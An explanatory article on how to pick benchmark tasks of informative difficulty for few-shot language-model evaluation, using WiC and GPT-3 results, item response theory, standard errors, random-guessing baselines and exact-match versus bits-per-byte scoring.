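# Choosing Benchmark Tasks of Informative Difficulty for Few-Shot Evaluation of Language Models

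## What benchmark tasks measure and how their scores are read

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to compare language models, which are computer systems that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. If the questions are so hard that every model guesses, or so easy that every model gets them right, the models get similar scores even if their abilities differ greatly. Choosing tasks of informative difficulty means finding questions between those extremes for the models being compared and the method used to question them.

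An item is a single question scored on its own. A task is a set of items of one kind with one scoring rule, such as a trivia quiz or a set of product reviews to sort into favourable and unfavourable. A suite is a collection of tasks that researchers report together. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) is a suite of eight English tasks, and a model's overall score is the plain average of its eight task scores.

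### GPT-3 and the Word-in-Context task

A year later OpenAI tested GPT-3 on that suite. GPT-3 was a base model, trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions, so *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) used few-shot prompting to convey each task. The prompt, which is the text the model has to continue, contained 32 solved examples, called shots, followed by the item to answer. GPT-3 did well on several of the tasks, but on Word-in-Context (WiC) it got 49.4% right. Each WiC item has two possible answers, so random guessing would get about 50%.

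Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2018), in *WiC*, had built the task from the example sentences in dictionaries and similar resources. Each item has two short texts that share a word, and the model must decide whether the word has the same meaning in both. A prompt with two shots, in slightly simpler wording than GPT-3 received, looks like this:

```
Air pollution.
Open a window and let in some air.
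Is "air" used in the same way in both? yes

Justify the margins.
The end justifies the means.
Is "justify" used in the same way in both? no

Room and board.
He nailed boards across the windows.
Is "board" used in the same way in both?
```

The right continuation is "no". The table lists accuracies from Brown and colleagues on five of the eight tasks, and shows how much WiC differed from the others. The last column gives the accuracy of BERT-Large, an older and far smaller model, after fine-tuning, which means adjusting a model's internal numbers using a task's own training data.

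| Task | What the model decides | Guessing (%) | GPT-3, 32 shots (%) | BERT-Large, fine-tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | Which of two sentences is the cause or effect of a third | 50 | 92.0 | 70.6 |
| BoolQ | Yes or no to a question about a passage | 50 | 76.4 | 77.4 |
| CB | Whether a text supports, contradicts or leaves open a statement | 33 | 75.6 | 83.6 |
| RTE | Whether one text implies another | 50 | 69.0 | 71.7 |
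| WiC | Whether a word has the same meaning twice | 50 | 49.4 | 69.6 |

GPT-3's score of 49.4% on WiC is consistent with random guessing, which would score within about 2.6 points of 50% on the task's 1,400 test items 95% of the time. Brown and colleagues also tried several other phrasings, but none produced a strong score. So GPT-3 could not do this task from a few examples in any of the ways they tried.

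WiC was no help in comparing versions of GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in eight sizes. *It's Not Just Size That Matters* (Schick and Schütze, 2020) lists each version's scores on the smaller sets of items reserved for development. On WiC, the version with 350 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training) got 55.0%, the version with 13 billion got 51.1%, and the full version with 175 billion got 55.3%. On COPA, the same three versions got 64%, 86% and 92%. Someone who saw only the WiC scores would have concluded that making the model 500 times larger had not improved it.

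The cause also could not be determined from the score. Brown and colleagues suspected GPT-3's design, since it reads text only from left to right and WiC requires comparing two texts. There was already some evidence against this. Schick and Schütze used a different method to train ALBERT, a model that reads in both directions, on 32 examples, and it got 50.7% on the WiC test items. A much larger model trained on the full training set reached 76.9%. A shortage of examples would explain that pattern about as well as reading direction would, though ALBERT's very small size may also have been the cause.

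Later results made the design explanation much less convincing. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) compared models given a single shot. GPT-3 and DeepMind's Chinchilla stayed at chance on WiC even at their largest sizes. Google's PaLM rose above chance when it grew from 62 to 540 billion parameters, without the design change that Brown and colleagues had proposed. The larger PaLM took roughly eight times as much computation to train as GPT-3. Researchers dispute whether abilities appear as suddenly as such results suggest. In 2020, a score of 49.4% was equally consistent with models of this kind never managing WiC and with a sufficiently larger one managing it.

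### What the examples in a prompt contribute

In-context learning occurs when examples in a model's prompt improve its performance on a task without changing its weights. Researchers usually measure it by comparing a few-shot score with a zero-shot score, for which the prompt has no solved examples. The difference varies widely between tasks. Brown and colleagues found that GPT-3's score on WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, rose from 14.4% with no examples to 25.3% with one and 41.5% with 64. On TriviaQA, another set of factual questions, examples raised its score only from 64.3% to 71.2%. They suggest that the questions in WebQuestions, or the style of their answers, were unlike GPT-3's training data, so the model had more to learn from the prompt.

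A few-shot score therefore reflects both what the model could do without the examples and what it gained from them, and two tasks with the same score can have very different proportions of each. Brown and colleagues also acknowledged that they did not know whether a model learns a new task from the examples or only recognises one it had seen during training. They thought the answer probably differed from task to task.

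### Answer formats and chance levels

In a classification task, all items share the same set of possible labels. *FewCLUE* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2021), a suite of Chinese few-shot tasks, includes a set of online shopping reviews. One reviewer writes that the packaging is a little worn but the product sounds good, and the correct label is "positive". The usual metric is accuracy, the share of items that the model labels correctly. The chance level is the accuracy expected from guessing, which is 1/k for k equally common labels. This is 50% for the two review labels, 6.7% for a task in the same suite with 15 categories of news headline, and 0.8% for one with 119 categories of phone app.

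The 1/k rule fails when some labels are much more common than others, because a model that always gives the most common label then scores above 1/k. CB in the table above has this problem, with relatively few items in its "neutral" class. Wang and colleagues therefore score it by F1 as well as by accuracy. F1 for a label combines precision, the share of the model's uses of that label that were right, and recall, the share of items that should have received the label and did. Averaging F1 over the labels gives a rare label as much weight as a common one. GPT-3 reached 75.6% accuracy on CB but an F1 of only 52.0, which suggests that it did badly on at least one label.

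In multiple-choice tasks, by contrast, the options change from item to item. One COPA item states that someone's body cast a shadow over the grass and asks whether the cause was that the sun was rising or that the grass was cut. The metric is again accuracy, and the chance level is 1/k, which is 25% for the common four-option question and 14.3% for a FewCLUE task with seven candidate idioms. The model need not write an answer. Brown and colleagues computed the probability GPT-3 assigned to each option as a continuation of the prompt, adjusted it for the option's length on most tasks, and took the highest-scoring option as the model's answer. They treated two-label classification the same way, with words such as "True" and "False" as the options. Other evaluators list the options with letters and score the letters instead. The choice of scoring method can make a task harder or easier.

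In generative question answering the model has to produce the answer itself. One TriviaQA item asks which twentieth-century artist painted *Nude Descending a Staircase*. The answer key accepts "Marcel Duchamp", "Duchamp" and a number of variants, among them the pseudonym "R. Mutt". Under exact match, an answer earns the mark only if it is the same as one of the accepted strings. Word-overlap F1 gives partial credit. With P for the share of the model's words that appear in the accepted answer, and R for the share of the accepted answer's words that appear in the model's, it is

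F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

If a model writes "French painter Marcel Duchamp" and the answer key has "Marcel Duchamp", precision is 2/4, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67. Exact match gives the answer zero, although most readers would call it correct. The chance level under exact match is close to zero because the model has no answer options to guess from.

Readers need to know a task's format to interpret a score. GPT-3 got 29.9% on Natural Questions, a free-text task, which was respectable given that a fine-tuned model built for such questions got 36.6%. The same score would be barely better than guessing on a four-option task, and far worse than guessing on WiC, which has two options.

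### Floor, ceiling and validity

The floor of a task is the lowest score that a model without the tested ability would get. It can be higher than chance if the items contain an easier clue, so chance is not always the right baseline. WiC seems to contain such a clue. Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados tested a simple method that averages the word vectors of each text and measures how similar the two averages are, without singling out the target word. With a tuned threshold, it scored 58.7%, while two of the more sophisticated systems of the time, which did take context into account, scored 57.7% and 59.3%. Similar contexts are legitimate evidence of similar meaning, but a trained system that scores 58% on WiC has not shown that it represents the meaning of the target word.

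The ceiling is the highest score that a task allows in practice, often below 100% because some answer keys are wrong or debatable. To estimate it for WiC, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados gave four people 100 items each, without a dictionary. They averaged 80%, and pairs who labelled the same items agreed on 80% of them. This estimate is rough, and a model that has learned the dictionaries' conventions from training data could exceed it. If it is right, WiC has a usable range of about 30 points, from 50% to 80%, or closer to 20 points if the crude method's score is the real floor.

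A task is saturated when the best models score so close to the ceiling that their scores no longer distinguish them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) uses "stagnation" for cases where the best models are indistinguishable but their scores are not near the ceiling. A better model may still end stagnation. SuperGLUE was created because its predecessor, GLUE, had little room left for improvement after little more than a year. By July 2019, the best system scored 88.4 on GLUE, above the estimated human score of 87.1.

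A task that leaves plenty of room for higher scores can still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Problems with it are most serious when a benchmark is said to measure a broad ability. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) uses GLUE and SuperGLUE as examples because their creators presented a handful of specific tasks as an evaluation of general-purpose language understanding.

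It also arises for a claim as narrow as WiC's. In *WiC is Not WSD*, Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026), a group that includes both of WiC's creators, tested six newer open models on fresh items of the same kind. On the set with fine distinctions, the models averaged 67.7% without a list of possible meanings and 71.9% with the list in the prompt. The group argues that part of the difficulty is that WiC never specifies how different two uses must be to count as different meanings. (Is a sports club the same sort of "club" as a committee that takes administrative decisions?) Annotators also reviewed 140 answers marked wrong under the key and sided with the model on 76 of them. Because the sample contained only supposed errors, it doesn't show how many of the credited answers were undeserved. But the 76 answers make it hard to treat a WiC score as a pure measure of whether a model understands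 words in context, since the score partly reflects agreement with lexicographers about where one meaning stops and the next begins.

### What an evaluation is for

How hard a task should be depends on what the evaluator wants to find out, and people run evaluations for at least three purposes.

One use of benchmark scores is to follow a single training run. Developers test the same model repeatedly as it trains, to see whether it is improving and whether a change of method has helped. They need a task on which scores start rising early and then climb steadily, and the final score may hardly matter. For example, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, trained four small networks of different designs to label images from examples given in the same sequence. All four finished close to 100%, so comparing only the finished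 networks would have shown little difference. Scores recorded during training showed that the conventional twelve-layer network acquired the ability later than the other three.

To rank finished models, their scores on a task must differ by much more than any one model's score varies at random. Akhtar and colleagues attribute the value of benchmarks to this ability to distinguish between models, and Xu and colleagues required FewCLUE tasks to be "challenging and discriminative". COPA was useful for ranking the sizes of GPT-3 in 2020, but WiC was not.

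An evaluator may also want to know whether a model has crossed a threshold, such as doing a task at all or doing it as well as a person. The task then doesn't need to separate current models. One that they all fail can be the right choice, because the first score clearly above the floor shows that a model has begun to do the task. WiC served this purpose rather well, since Wei and colleagues could see PaLM score above the floor on it when GPT-3 had not. A saturated task can no longer rank models, but Akhtar and colleagues point out that if the benchmark was valid, saturation means the task can count as solved.

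Wang and colleagues chose the SuperGLUE tasks to rank models. They started with about 30 proposals and discarded, among others, those that people found too hard without extensive training and those that were too easy for a BERT-based system. They kept WiC, and its difficulty suited the models they had in mind: fine-tuned BERT-Large scored 69.6%, between chance (50%) and human performance (80%). A year later, Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on the same kind of items, using 32 examples instead of a training set of several thousand, and it scored at chance. A task's difficulty depends on the model and on how the task is presented, so a task that suits one evaluation may be useless in another.

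## Why tasks of middling difficulty tell models apart best

To rank models, an evaluator needs score gaps that are large compared with the random error. A task's difficulty affects both the gaps and the error, and the most informative tasks have the highest ratio of gap to error.

### Random error in an accuracy

Suppose a model has probability p of answering each item correctly and answers n items independently. The standard error of its accuracy, which is roughly how far the measured accuracy tends to fall from p, is

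SE = √(p(1 − p) / n).

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting a standard error next to every score. Miller treats the items as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions, so the standard error includes chance variation in both the choice of items and the model's answers. When the number of items n is large, the measured accuracy falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy p about 95% of the time. For two models A and B tested separately, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is √(SE_A² + SE_B²).

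On COPA's 100 development items, the 350-million-parameter version of GPT-3 scored 64%, the 13-billion version 86% and the full model 92%. The 22-point gap between the first two is 3.7 standard errors of the difference, but the 6-point gap between the last two is only 1.4. So COPA clearly separated the two smaller versions, but left some doubt about whether the full model was any better than the 13-billion one. Four times as many items would have halved these standard errors.

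The formula gives the smallest standard errors for very easy and very hard tasks. With 1,000 items, the standard error is 1.6 points for a model that scores 50% and 0.3 points for one that scores 99%. But the gap between two models that both score about 99% is also tiny. To compare the two effects, we need to know how accuracy changes with ability.

### Ability, difficulty and information

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that describe this relationship. Psychologists developed it for human exams, and one of the standard treatments is Lord (1980), in *Applications of Item Response Theory To Practical Testing Problems*. In the two-parameter logistic model, the probability of a right answer is

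p = logistic(a(θ − b)), where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination, which sets how sharply p rises with ability. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. Ability and difficulty are both measured in logits. With a = 1, an extra half logit of ability multiplies the odds of a right answer by 1.65, raising a 50% chance to 62%. This scale suits language models fairly well. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026) found in *Item Response Scaling Laws* that ability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training computation, so each doubling of computation adds about the same number of logits.

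Researchers estimate all these quantities together from a table of which models got which items right. For example, *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) fitted the two-parameter model to the results of 102 language models on six benchmarks. The method assumes that one number can summarise a model's ability on a benchmark, which is only approximately true. *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes two models whose total scores differ by seven items out of 5,761, although which model scores higher changes from task to task.

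The case for middling difficulty follows in a few lines. If ability rises by a small amount δ, accuracy rises by a·p(1 − p)·δ, because a·p(1 − p) is the slope of the logistic curve. The standard error for one item is √(p(1 − p)). Dividing the slope by this error and squaring the result gives the Fisher information of the item:

I = a²p(1 − p).

Random error peaks at 50%, as the first formula showed, but the slope also peaks there and has a larger effect on information. Information therefore reaches its maximum, a²/4, where ability equals difficulty.

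Information adds up over items, and the standard error of a model's estimated ability is about 1 / √(total information). With 100 items of discrimination 1, all with difficulty equal to the model's ability, the total information is 25 and the standard error is 0.2 logits.

The peak is fairly flat, so "middling" covers a wide range. An item that a model has a 70% chance of getting right still provides 84% of the maximum information. At 90% this falls to 36%, and at 99% to 4%. It is therefore worth replacing a task on which every model scores 99%, but hardly worth moving one from 70% to 50%.

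An item's information also depends on its discrimination (a), and its peak information grows with the square of a. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) found that discrimination varied by roughly a factor of ten within each of eight safety benchmarks, which would mean a factor of about a hundred in peak information. An item with a = 2 that is one logit too easy provides more information (0.42) than a perfectly placed item with a = 1 (0.25). But when both are three logits off, the item with a = 2 provides less information, because its curve has already flattened out.

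### How guessing moves the best accuracy upwards

The two-parameter model lets accuracy fall to zero on very hard items, which is wrong for tasks where guessing earns marks. The three-parameter model, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) credits to the statistician Allan Birnbaum's work of 1968, adds a lower limit c:

p = c + (1 − c)·logistic(a(θ − b)).

One way to read this is that the model either knows the answer, with the probability that the logistic term gives, or guesses and succeeds with probability c. The slope is now a(p − c)(1 − p) / (1 − c), and dividing its square by p(1 − p) gives

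I = a² · ((1 − p) / p) · ((p − c) / (1 − c))².

Setting the derivative to zero leads to the equation 2p² − p − c = 0, so the most informative accuracy is

p* = (1 + √(1 + 8c)) / 4.

| Lower limit c | Typical format | Halfway from c to 100% | Most informative accuracy | Peak information compared with no guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Free text | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.1 | Ten options | 55% | 58.5% | 82% |
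| 0.25 | Four options | 62.5% | 68% | 62% |
| 0.5 | Two options | 75% | 81% | 36% |

The best accuracy is always a little above the halfway point between guessing and a perfect score, so aiming for 50% on a four-option task makes it too hard. The last column shows how much information the answer format loses even at the ideal difficulty. A two-option task needs about 2.8 times as many items as a free-text task with the same discrimination to measure ability equally precisely.

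These formulas also assume that a sufficiently able model would get everything right. If the ceiling on WiC is instead 80%, the average human accuracy, then by the same method the most informative accuracy is near 66%, and WiC provides only about a tenth as much information there as a free-text task could.

The value of c for a language model need not be 1/k. In human testing it is often below the chance level, which is why *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* calls it a pseudo-chance level. For language models, *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) notes that it may reflect a preference for certain answers, the wording of the prompt or memorised items as well as guessing. Adding c does not always improve the fit. It consistently helped on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, but results on the other benchmarks were mixed. Fonseca Rivera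 and colleagues found that, by one standard criterion, it helped on only one of their eight benchmarks, as one would expect, since their models wrote free-text responses instead of choosing from options. On multiple-choice tasks the chance level is a reasonable first value for c, although an evaluator who tries many prompts and keeps the best score needs a higher baseline.

### How many items it takes to separate two models

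Take two models half a logit apart and a set of equally difficult four-option items, with a = 1 and c = 0.25. How many items does it take before the expected gap between their accuracies equals two standard errors? With accuracies p_A and p_B, the number is

n = 4 · [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / (p_A − p_B)².

The table gives the answer for three levels of difficulty, with free-text items (c = 0) for comparison.

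| Difficulty of the items | Free text: accuracies | Free text: items needed | Four options: accuracies | Four options: items needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midway between the two models | 43.8% and 56.2% | 130 | 57.8% and 67.2% | 210 |
| 4 to 4.5 logits too easy | 98.2% and 98.9% | 2,300 | 98.7% and 99.2% | 3,100 |
| 4 to 4.5 logits too hard | 1.1% and 1.8% | 2,300 | 25.8% and 26.3% | 56,000 |

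Two standard errors is a lenient target, because if the true gap is exactly that large, the measured gap will fall below the usual threshold for significance about half the time. To detect the gap 80% of the time, an evaluator needs nearly twice as many items, or about 420, 6,100 and 110,000 for the three four-option cases.

Without guessing, items that are too easy and items that are too hard are equally wasteful. With guessing, the hard items are 18 times as wasteful as the easy ones. The true gap between the models is about five items per thousand on both kinds of item, but luck affects scores more on the hard ones. On a thousand very easy items, the weaker model gets about 13 wrong and the stronger about 8, and each count typically varies by only three or four either way. On a thousand very hard items, each model gets around 250 right by guessing, and that count typically varies by 14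 either way, which is enough to hide the stronger model's five extra correct answers.

Each further logit away from middling difficulty multiplies the number of items needed by about 2.7 for easier tasks and about 7.4 for harder ones. The number grows faster for harder tasks because the gap between models' scores shrinks while the noise from guessing stays constant.

A multiple-choice task that is somewhat too easy is more likely to rank models correctly than one that is too hard by the same amount, provided the answer key is accurate. In the easy case above, one model makes about 42 errors in 3,100 items and the other about 26, so a few dozen wrong answers in the key would make the difference much harder to detect.

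### One threshold or many abilities

So far, all the items have had the same difficulty, which is the right design when only one level of ability matters. Lord (1953), in *Optimum Level of Item Difficulty*, says it is generally agreed that a free-response test with a single pass mark should consist of items that a borderline candidate has a 50% chance of getting right. For four-option items, that chance would be 68%, according to the table above.

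Lord's memorandum is mainly about a common misreading of this rule. Items that 10% of models get right are generally the wrong choice for identifying the best 10% of models, because weaker models sometimes get them right too. If the models' abilities are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one logit, and a = 1, about a quarter of all models will pass an item that a model at the top-10% cutoff has an even chance of passing. An item that only 10% of models pass would be much too hard for a model at the cutoff.

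The same reasoning applies to tests made up of a few very hard problems. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, acknowledges that nobody would object to a sample size of one if a model solved an important open problem, since it could not have done so by luck. But if success is that unlikely, the evaluator should expect a failure and learn almost nothing from it. If two models both fail, the test also doesn't show which is closer to succeeding.

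A benchmark for models that range widely in ability needs items that range widely in difficulty. If 400 free-text items with a = 1 all have difficulty 0, they measure a model of ability 0 with a standard error of 0.10 logits, but the error is 0.38 for a model four logits above or below. Spreading the same items evenly from −4 to +4 raises the error to 0.14 in the middle of that range but lowers it to 0.20 at either end.

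A single model moves through the whole range of ability as it trains. Hofmann and colleagues simulated a training run in which ability rose steadily over 50 checkpoints, and calculated how informative each item was in HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how everyday situations continue. The most informative items were very easy at the start and very difficult by the end. A fixed set therefore needs both very easy and very difficult items, unless the evaluator chooses different items for each model as its results come in.

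Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, offer a different argument for an even spread. Suppose one model is better than another by some average amount across the range of difficulty, but nobody knows at which difficulties it is better. If the advantage lies where a benchmark has few items, the scores will understate it. Only an even spread guarantees that the benchmark shows the full average advantage wherever it lies. They estimated item difficulties for 25 popular benchmarks and found that ten were far from even. The items in those ten would have to move by an average of at least 10% of the full difficulty range to match an even spread.

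Sun and colleagues also prove that a test can fail to detect an improvement, however often it is repeated, if the improvement affects only a stretch of difficulty no wider than the largest gap between neighbouring items. But in the one-parameter model they use to estimate difficulty, which gives every item the same discrimination, a rise in ability improves the chances of success on every item at once, and the effect stays above half its maximum over a stretch of about 3.5 logits. If that model were exactly right, no improvement could fall entirely within a narrow gap. Improvements can go unnoticed in this way only to the extent that language models improve in ways that a single ability fails to capture, such as learning one technique that solves one kind of moderately hard problem.

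Benchmark builders also have to allow for future models. *GIM* (2026), a set of 820 tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, has many items with difficulty above the ability of the strongest model tested (about 1.63). Those items will help keep the benchmark useful as models improve, but they provide less information about current models. With a = 1 and no guessing, an item three logits above a model's ability provides only 18% of the information of an item that matches it.

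### Asking both models the same items

The calculations above treated the two models' scores as independent. When both models answer the same items, an evaluator can compare them item by item, and this usually makes the error smaller. Miller gives the variance of the difference as

Var(A − B) = [Var(A) + Var(B) − 2·Cov(A, B)] / n,

where the covariance is positive if the models tend to succeed and fail on the same items. Suppose model A gets 240 of 400 items right and model B gets 260. Treated as separate tests, the gap of 5 points has a standard error of 3.4 points and could easily be chance. Now suppose the item-level results show that the models disagree on only 80 items, of which B alone gets 50 right and A alone gets 30. The standard error falls to 2.2 points, and the same gap is now 2.25 standard errors wide.

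Pairing would not have reduced the numbers in the worked example, because the items were equally difficult and nothing else in the example would make the two models' results correlate. Pairing helps when some items are hard for both models and others are easy for both, as in almost any real benchmark. It therefore makes up for part of the loss caused by a spread of difficulties.

Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many benchmarks, the variance of a paired difference is about equal to the variance of one model's score, so pairing roughly halves the number of items needed. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that score about 50% must differ by 11 points to be told apart without pairing and by 8 points with it. Also averaging over many answers to each problem reduces this to between 2 and 4 points, since much of the remaining noise comes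 from models' answers to the same question varying between attempts.

Miller uses the paired formula to work out how large a benchmark should be. In the example, each model's item scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, and the aim is to detect a gap of 3 points 80% of the time. Miller arrives at 969 items and advises that new benchmarks contain at least 1,000. The answer should be about 730, because a correlation of 0.5 reduces the variance from 1/6 to 1/12, not to 1/9 as Miller calculates. However, the example also assumes that the evaluator knows the exact probability of a right answer for each item. If each model gives a single answer that is either right or wrong, the same formula requires about 3,600 items, so the advised minimum of 1,000 is, if anything, low.

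All these formulas assume that items are independent. Questions about the same passage are not, because a model that misunderstands the passage may miss them all. On DROP, a reading benchmark with several questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for this grouping raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34, as much as losing about nine-tenths of the items would.

### Error bars on small sets

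Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed. Many tasks have too few items for this approximation to work. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of small benchmarks on which they knew the model's true accuracy. With 100 items, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer items they contained it even less often. Bootstrap intervals, computed by repeatedly resampling the observed results, also contained it less than 95% of the time.

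The approximation fails when a model gets every item right or every item wrong. If a model gets 20 out of 20 items right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as though the evaluator were certain that the model never makes mistakes. For the same result, the Wilson interval, an older formula designed for proportions, runs from 84% to 100%, and a Bayesian calculation that starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely gives 84% to 99.9%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either method for a single model. To compare two models on the same small set, they recommend a Bayesian version of the paired analysis, because the non-Bayesian intervals they tried missed the true difference too often. A Bayesian analysis that ignores the pairing is simpler and also reasonable, but the paired version can give narrower intervals.

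## Scores at or near chance

### Testing a score against guessing

A model that guesses on a four-option task will rarely score exactly 25%. If it guesses n items independently, with probability c of being right each time, the number of right answers X follows the binomial distribution:

P(X = k) = [n! / (k!(n − k)!)] · c^k · (1 − c)^(n − k).

Random guessing on 100 four-option items gets 25 right on average, with a standard deviation of 4.3. To test a model against chance, an evaluator adds up the probabilities that guessing would produce each score at least as high as the model's. Guessing gets 32 or more right about 7% of the time and 33 or more about 4.5% of the time, so a model needs 33 right to beat chance at the usual 5% level. With 1,000 items, it needs 274, or 27.4%.

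If the set is small, failing this test is weak evidence that a model is guessing. A model with a true accuracy of 30% will answer fewer than 33 of 100 items correctly about 70% of the time. The evaluator would need about 480 items to give that model an 80% chance of passing.

Scores far below chance are also informative. A guesser gets 17 or fewer right only about 4% of the time, so a model that keeps scoring below 17% isn't guessing. Something in the items is leading it to the wrong answers.

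### When one label is more common

Yauney and Mimno (2024) show in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* that guessing evenly among k labels gets 1/k of the items right on average, however unbalanced the labels are. But a model that favours the most common label can beat 1/k without using the items, as with CB earlier. If 70 of 100 product reviews are favourable, always answering "positive" gets 70%, and answering "positive" at random 80% of the time gets 62% on average. Both scores would pass a binomial test against 50%, which requires 59 right answers.

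The majority-class baseline, here 70%, is the score from always giving the most common label. Any model that beats it by a clear margin must be using the items, but a model that scores below it may be using them too. For example, a model that correctly labels 65% of the favourable reviews and 65% of the unfavourable ones can tell them apart to some degree, yet its accuracy of 65% is below the baseline.

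Averaging recall over the labels avoids this problem. If a model's answers don't depend on the items, its recall on each label is the rate at which it uses that label. Those rates add up to 1, so their average over k labels is 1/k. The model that always answers "positive" has recalls of 100% and 0%, which average 50%, while the model with 65% on each label averages 65%.

### The best of many prompts

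Few-shot scores vary with the choice of examples, their order and the wording of the prompt, so researchers often try many prompts and report the best result. A random guesser given many attempts would also score above chance on its best attempt. Yauney and Mimno therefore compare the best score from t prompts with the best score from t random guessers.

Let F(k) be the probability that one guesser gets at most k items right. The best of t independent guessers gets at most k right only if all of them do, which has probability F(k)^t. The best score is therefore exactly k with probability F(k)^t − F(k − 1)^t, and the expected best accuracy is

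(1/n) · Σ k · [F(k)^t − F(k − 1)^t], summed over k from 0 to n.

Yauney and Mimno call this the maximum random baseline. With one prompt, it equals the ordinary chance level. The table gives some values from the formula.

| Items | Options | One guesser (%) | Best of 10 (%) | Best of 200 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 50 | 58 | 64 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 50 | 52 | 54 |
| 100 | 4 | 25 | 32 | 37 |
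| 1,000 | 4 | 25 | 27 | 29 |

Beating the expected best score is still a lenient standard, because the best of t guessers will beat it roughly half the time. For a test at the 5% level, the threshold is the smallest score k for which 1 − F(k − 1)^t is below 0.05. On 100 two-option items, this threshold is 59 correct for a single prompt, 64 for the best of ten and 68 for the best of 200.

The formula assumes independent guessers. Prompts given to the same model usually produce overlapping answers, so 200 prompts offer fewer chances of a lucky score than 200 independent guessers would, and the baseline can be too strict. When labels are unbalanced, the baseline can be too lenient, because a single prompt that leads the model to always give the most common label reaches the majority-class baseline.

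To see how much the choice of baseline matters, Yauney and Mimno tested six models of about 7 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per weight. They used 16 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-bench Lite, a small subset of the crowd-sourced BIG-bench suite of more than 200 tasks. They limited each task to 200 items and tried up to 200 choices of examples for each model with one, two and four shots. Of the 288 best scores, 255 were above ordinary chance, but 56 of these (22%) did not beat the maximum random baseline. Without compression, the number was 40, or 16% of the scores above ordinary chance. Five tasks accounted for 51 of the 56 cases and eight tasks had none, so the ordinary baseline is misleading mainly on tasks that are very hard for these models.

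The problem is smaller when researchers use fewer prompts or more items. Yauney and Mimno re-examined published results from an experiment that tried ten phrasings of the instructions on each of 15 hard BIG-bench tasks. Only 3.3% of the scores above chance failed the stronger test. In another experiment, which used 320 prompt templates but 1,000 items per task, 5 of 51 such scores failed.

They also checked whether beating the stronger baseline, the maximum random baseline, predicts performance on new items. They split each task at random, used three-quarters of the items to pick the best prompt, and tested that prompt on the remaining quarter. When the winning score beat ordinary chance, the prompt also beat chance on the held-out items 81% of the time. When it beat the maximum random baseline, the figure was 92%. However, the stronger baseline rejected 21% of the prompts that went on to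 beat chance, compared with 2% for the ordinary one, and its overall share of correct predictions was slightly lower (79% against 82%). This stricter cutoff suits an evaluator who cares more about avoiding false claims of success than about missing real ones. The check was also fairly easy to pass, since the held-out sets had at most 50 items and any score above chance counted, so a pure guesser would have passed nearly half the time.

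Readers can apply the correction only if they know how many prompts the researchers tried. Yauney and Mimno looked at 20 randomly chosen papers on in-context learning from a 2023 conference. Three stated that their scores were the best over several prompts, and only one of those gave the number of times the evaluation items were used.

### How exact match hides progress

A score at the floor can also make a model look worse than it is. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Under exact match, an answer of L tokens counts as correct only if every token is right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability p^L.

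| Chance of getting each token right | Five-token answer right (%) | Ten-token answer right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.1 |
| 0.7 | 17 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 59 | 35 |
| 0.95 | 77 | 60 |

For ten-token answers, raising per-token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.7 adds less than 3 points to the score, while raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 adds 32. On a set of 50 items, a model with a per-token accuracy of 0.7 has about a one in four chance of scoring zero. Testing increasingly large models this way could therefore produce several scores near zero followed by a sudden rise, even if the models had been improving steadily.

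The independence assumption is false for real answers. A model that has correctly written "Marcel" is more likely to continue with "Duchamp". The formula therefore does not predict a particular model's exact score, but it does show how steady progress can look sudden.

### Answer probability and bits-per-byte

A continuous measure can show improvements that leave the number of correct answers unchanged. The simplest such measure is answer probability, the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer text as a continuation of the prompt. It is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it.

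Long answers have very low probabilities, so evaluators often take the logarithm and divide by the answer's length. This gives bits-per-byte:

bits-per-byte = −log₂ P(answer | prompt) / (number of bytes in the answer).

A byte stores one ordinary English letter or space. Dividing by bytes makes models comparable even if they split text into different tokens. Fewer bits per byte is better. "Marcel Duchamp" takes 14 bytes. A model that gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000 needs 10.0 bits, or 0.71 bits per byte, and one that gives it 1 in 100 needs 6.6 bits, or 0.47 per byte. Both models will usually get the question wrong under exact match, although the second is ten times as likely to produce the correct answer.

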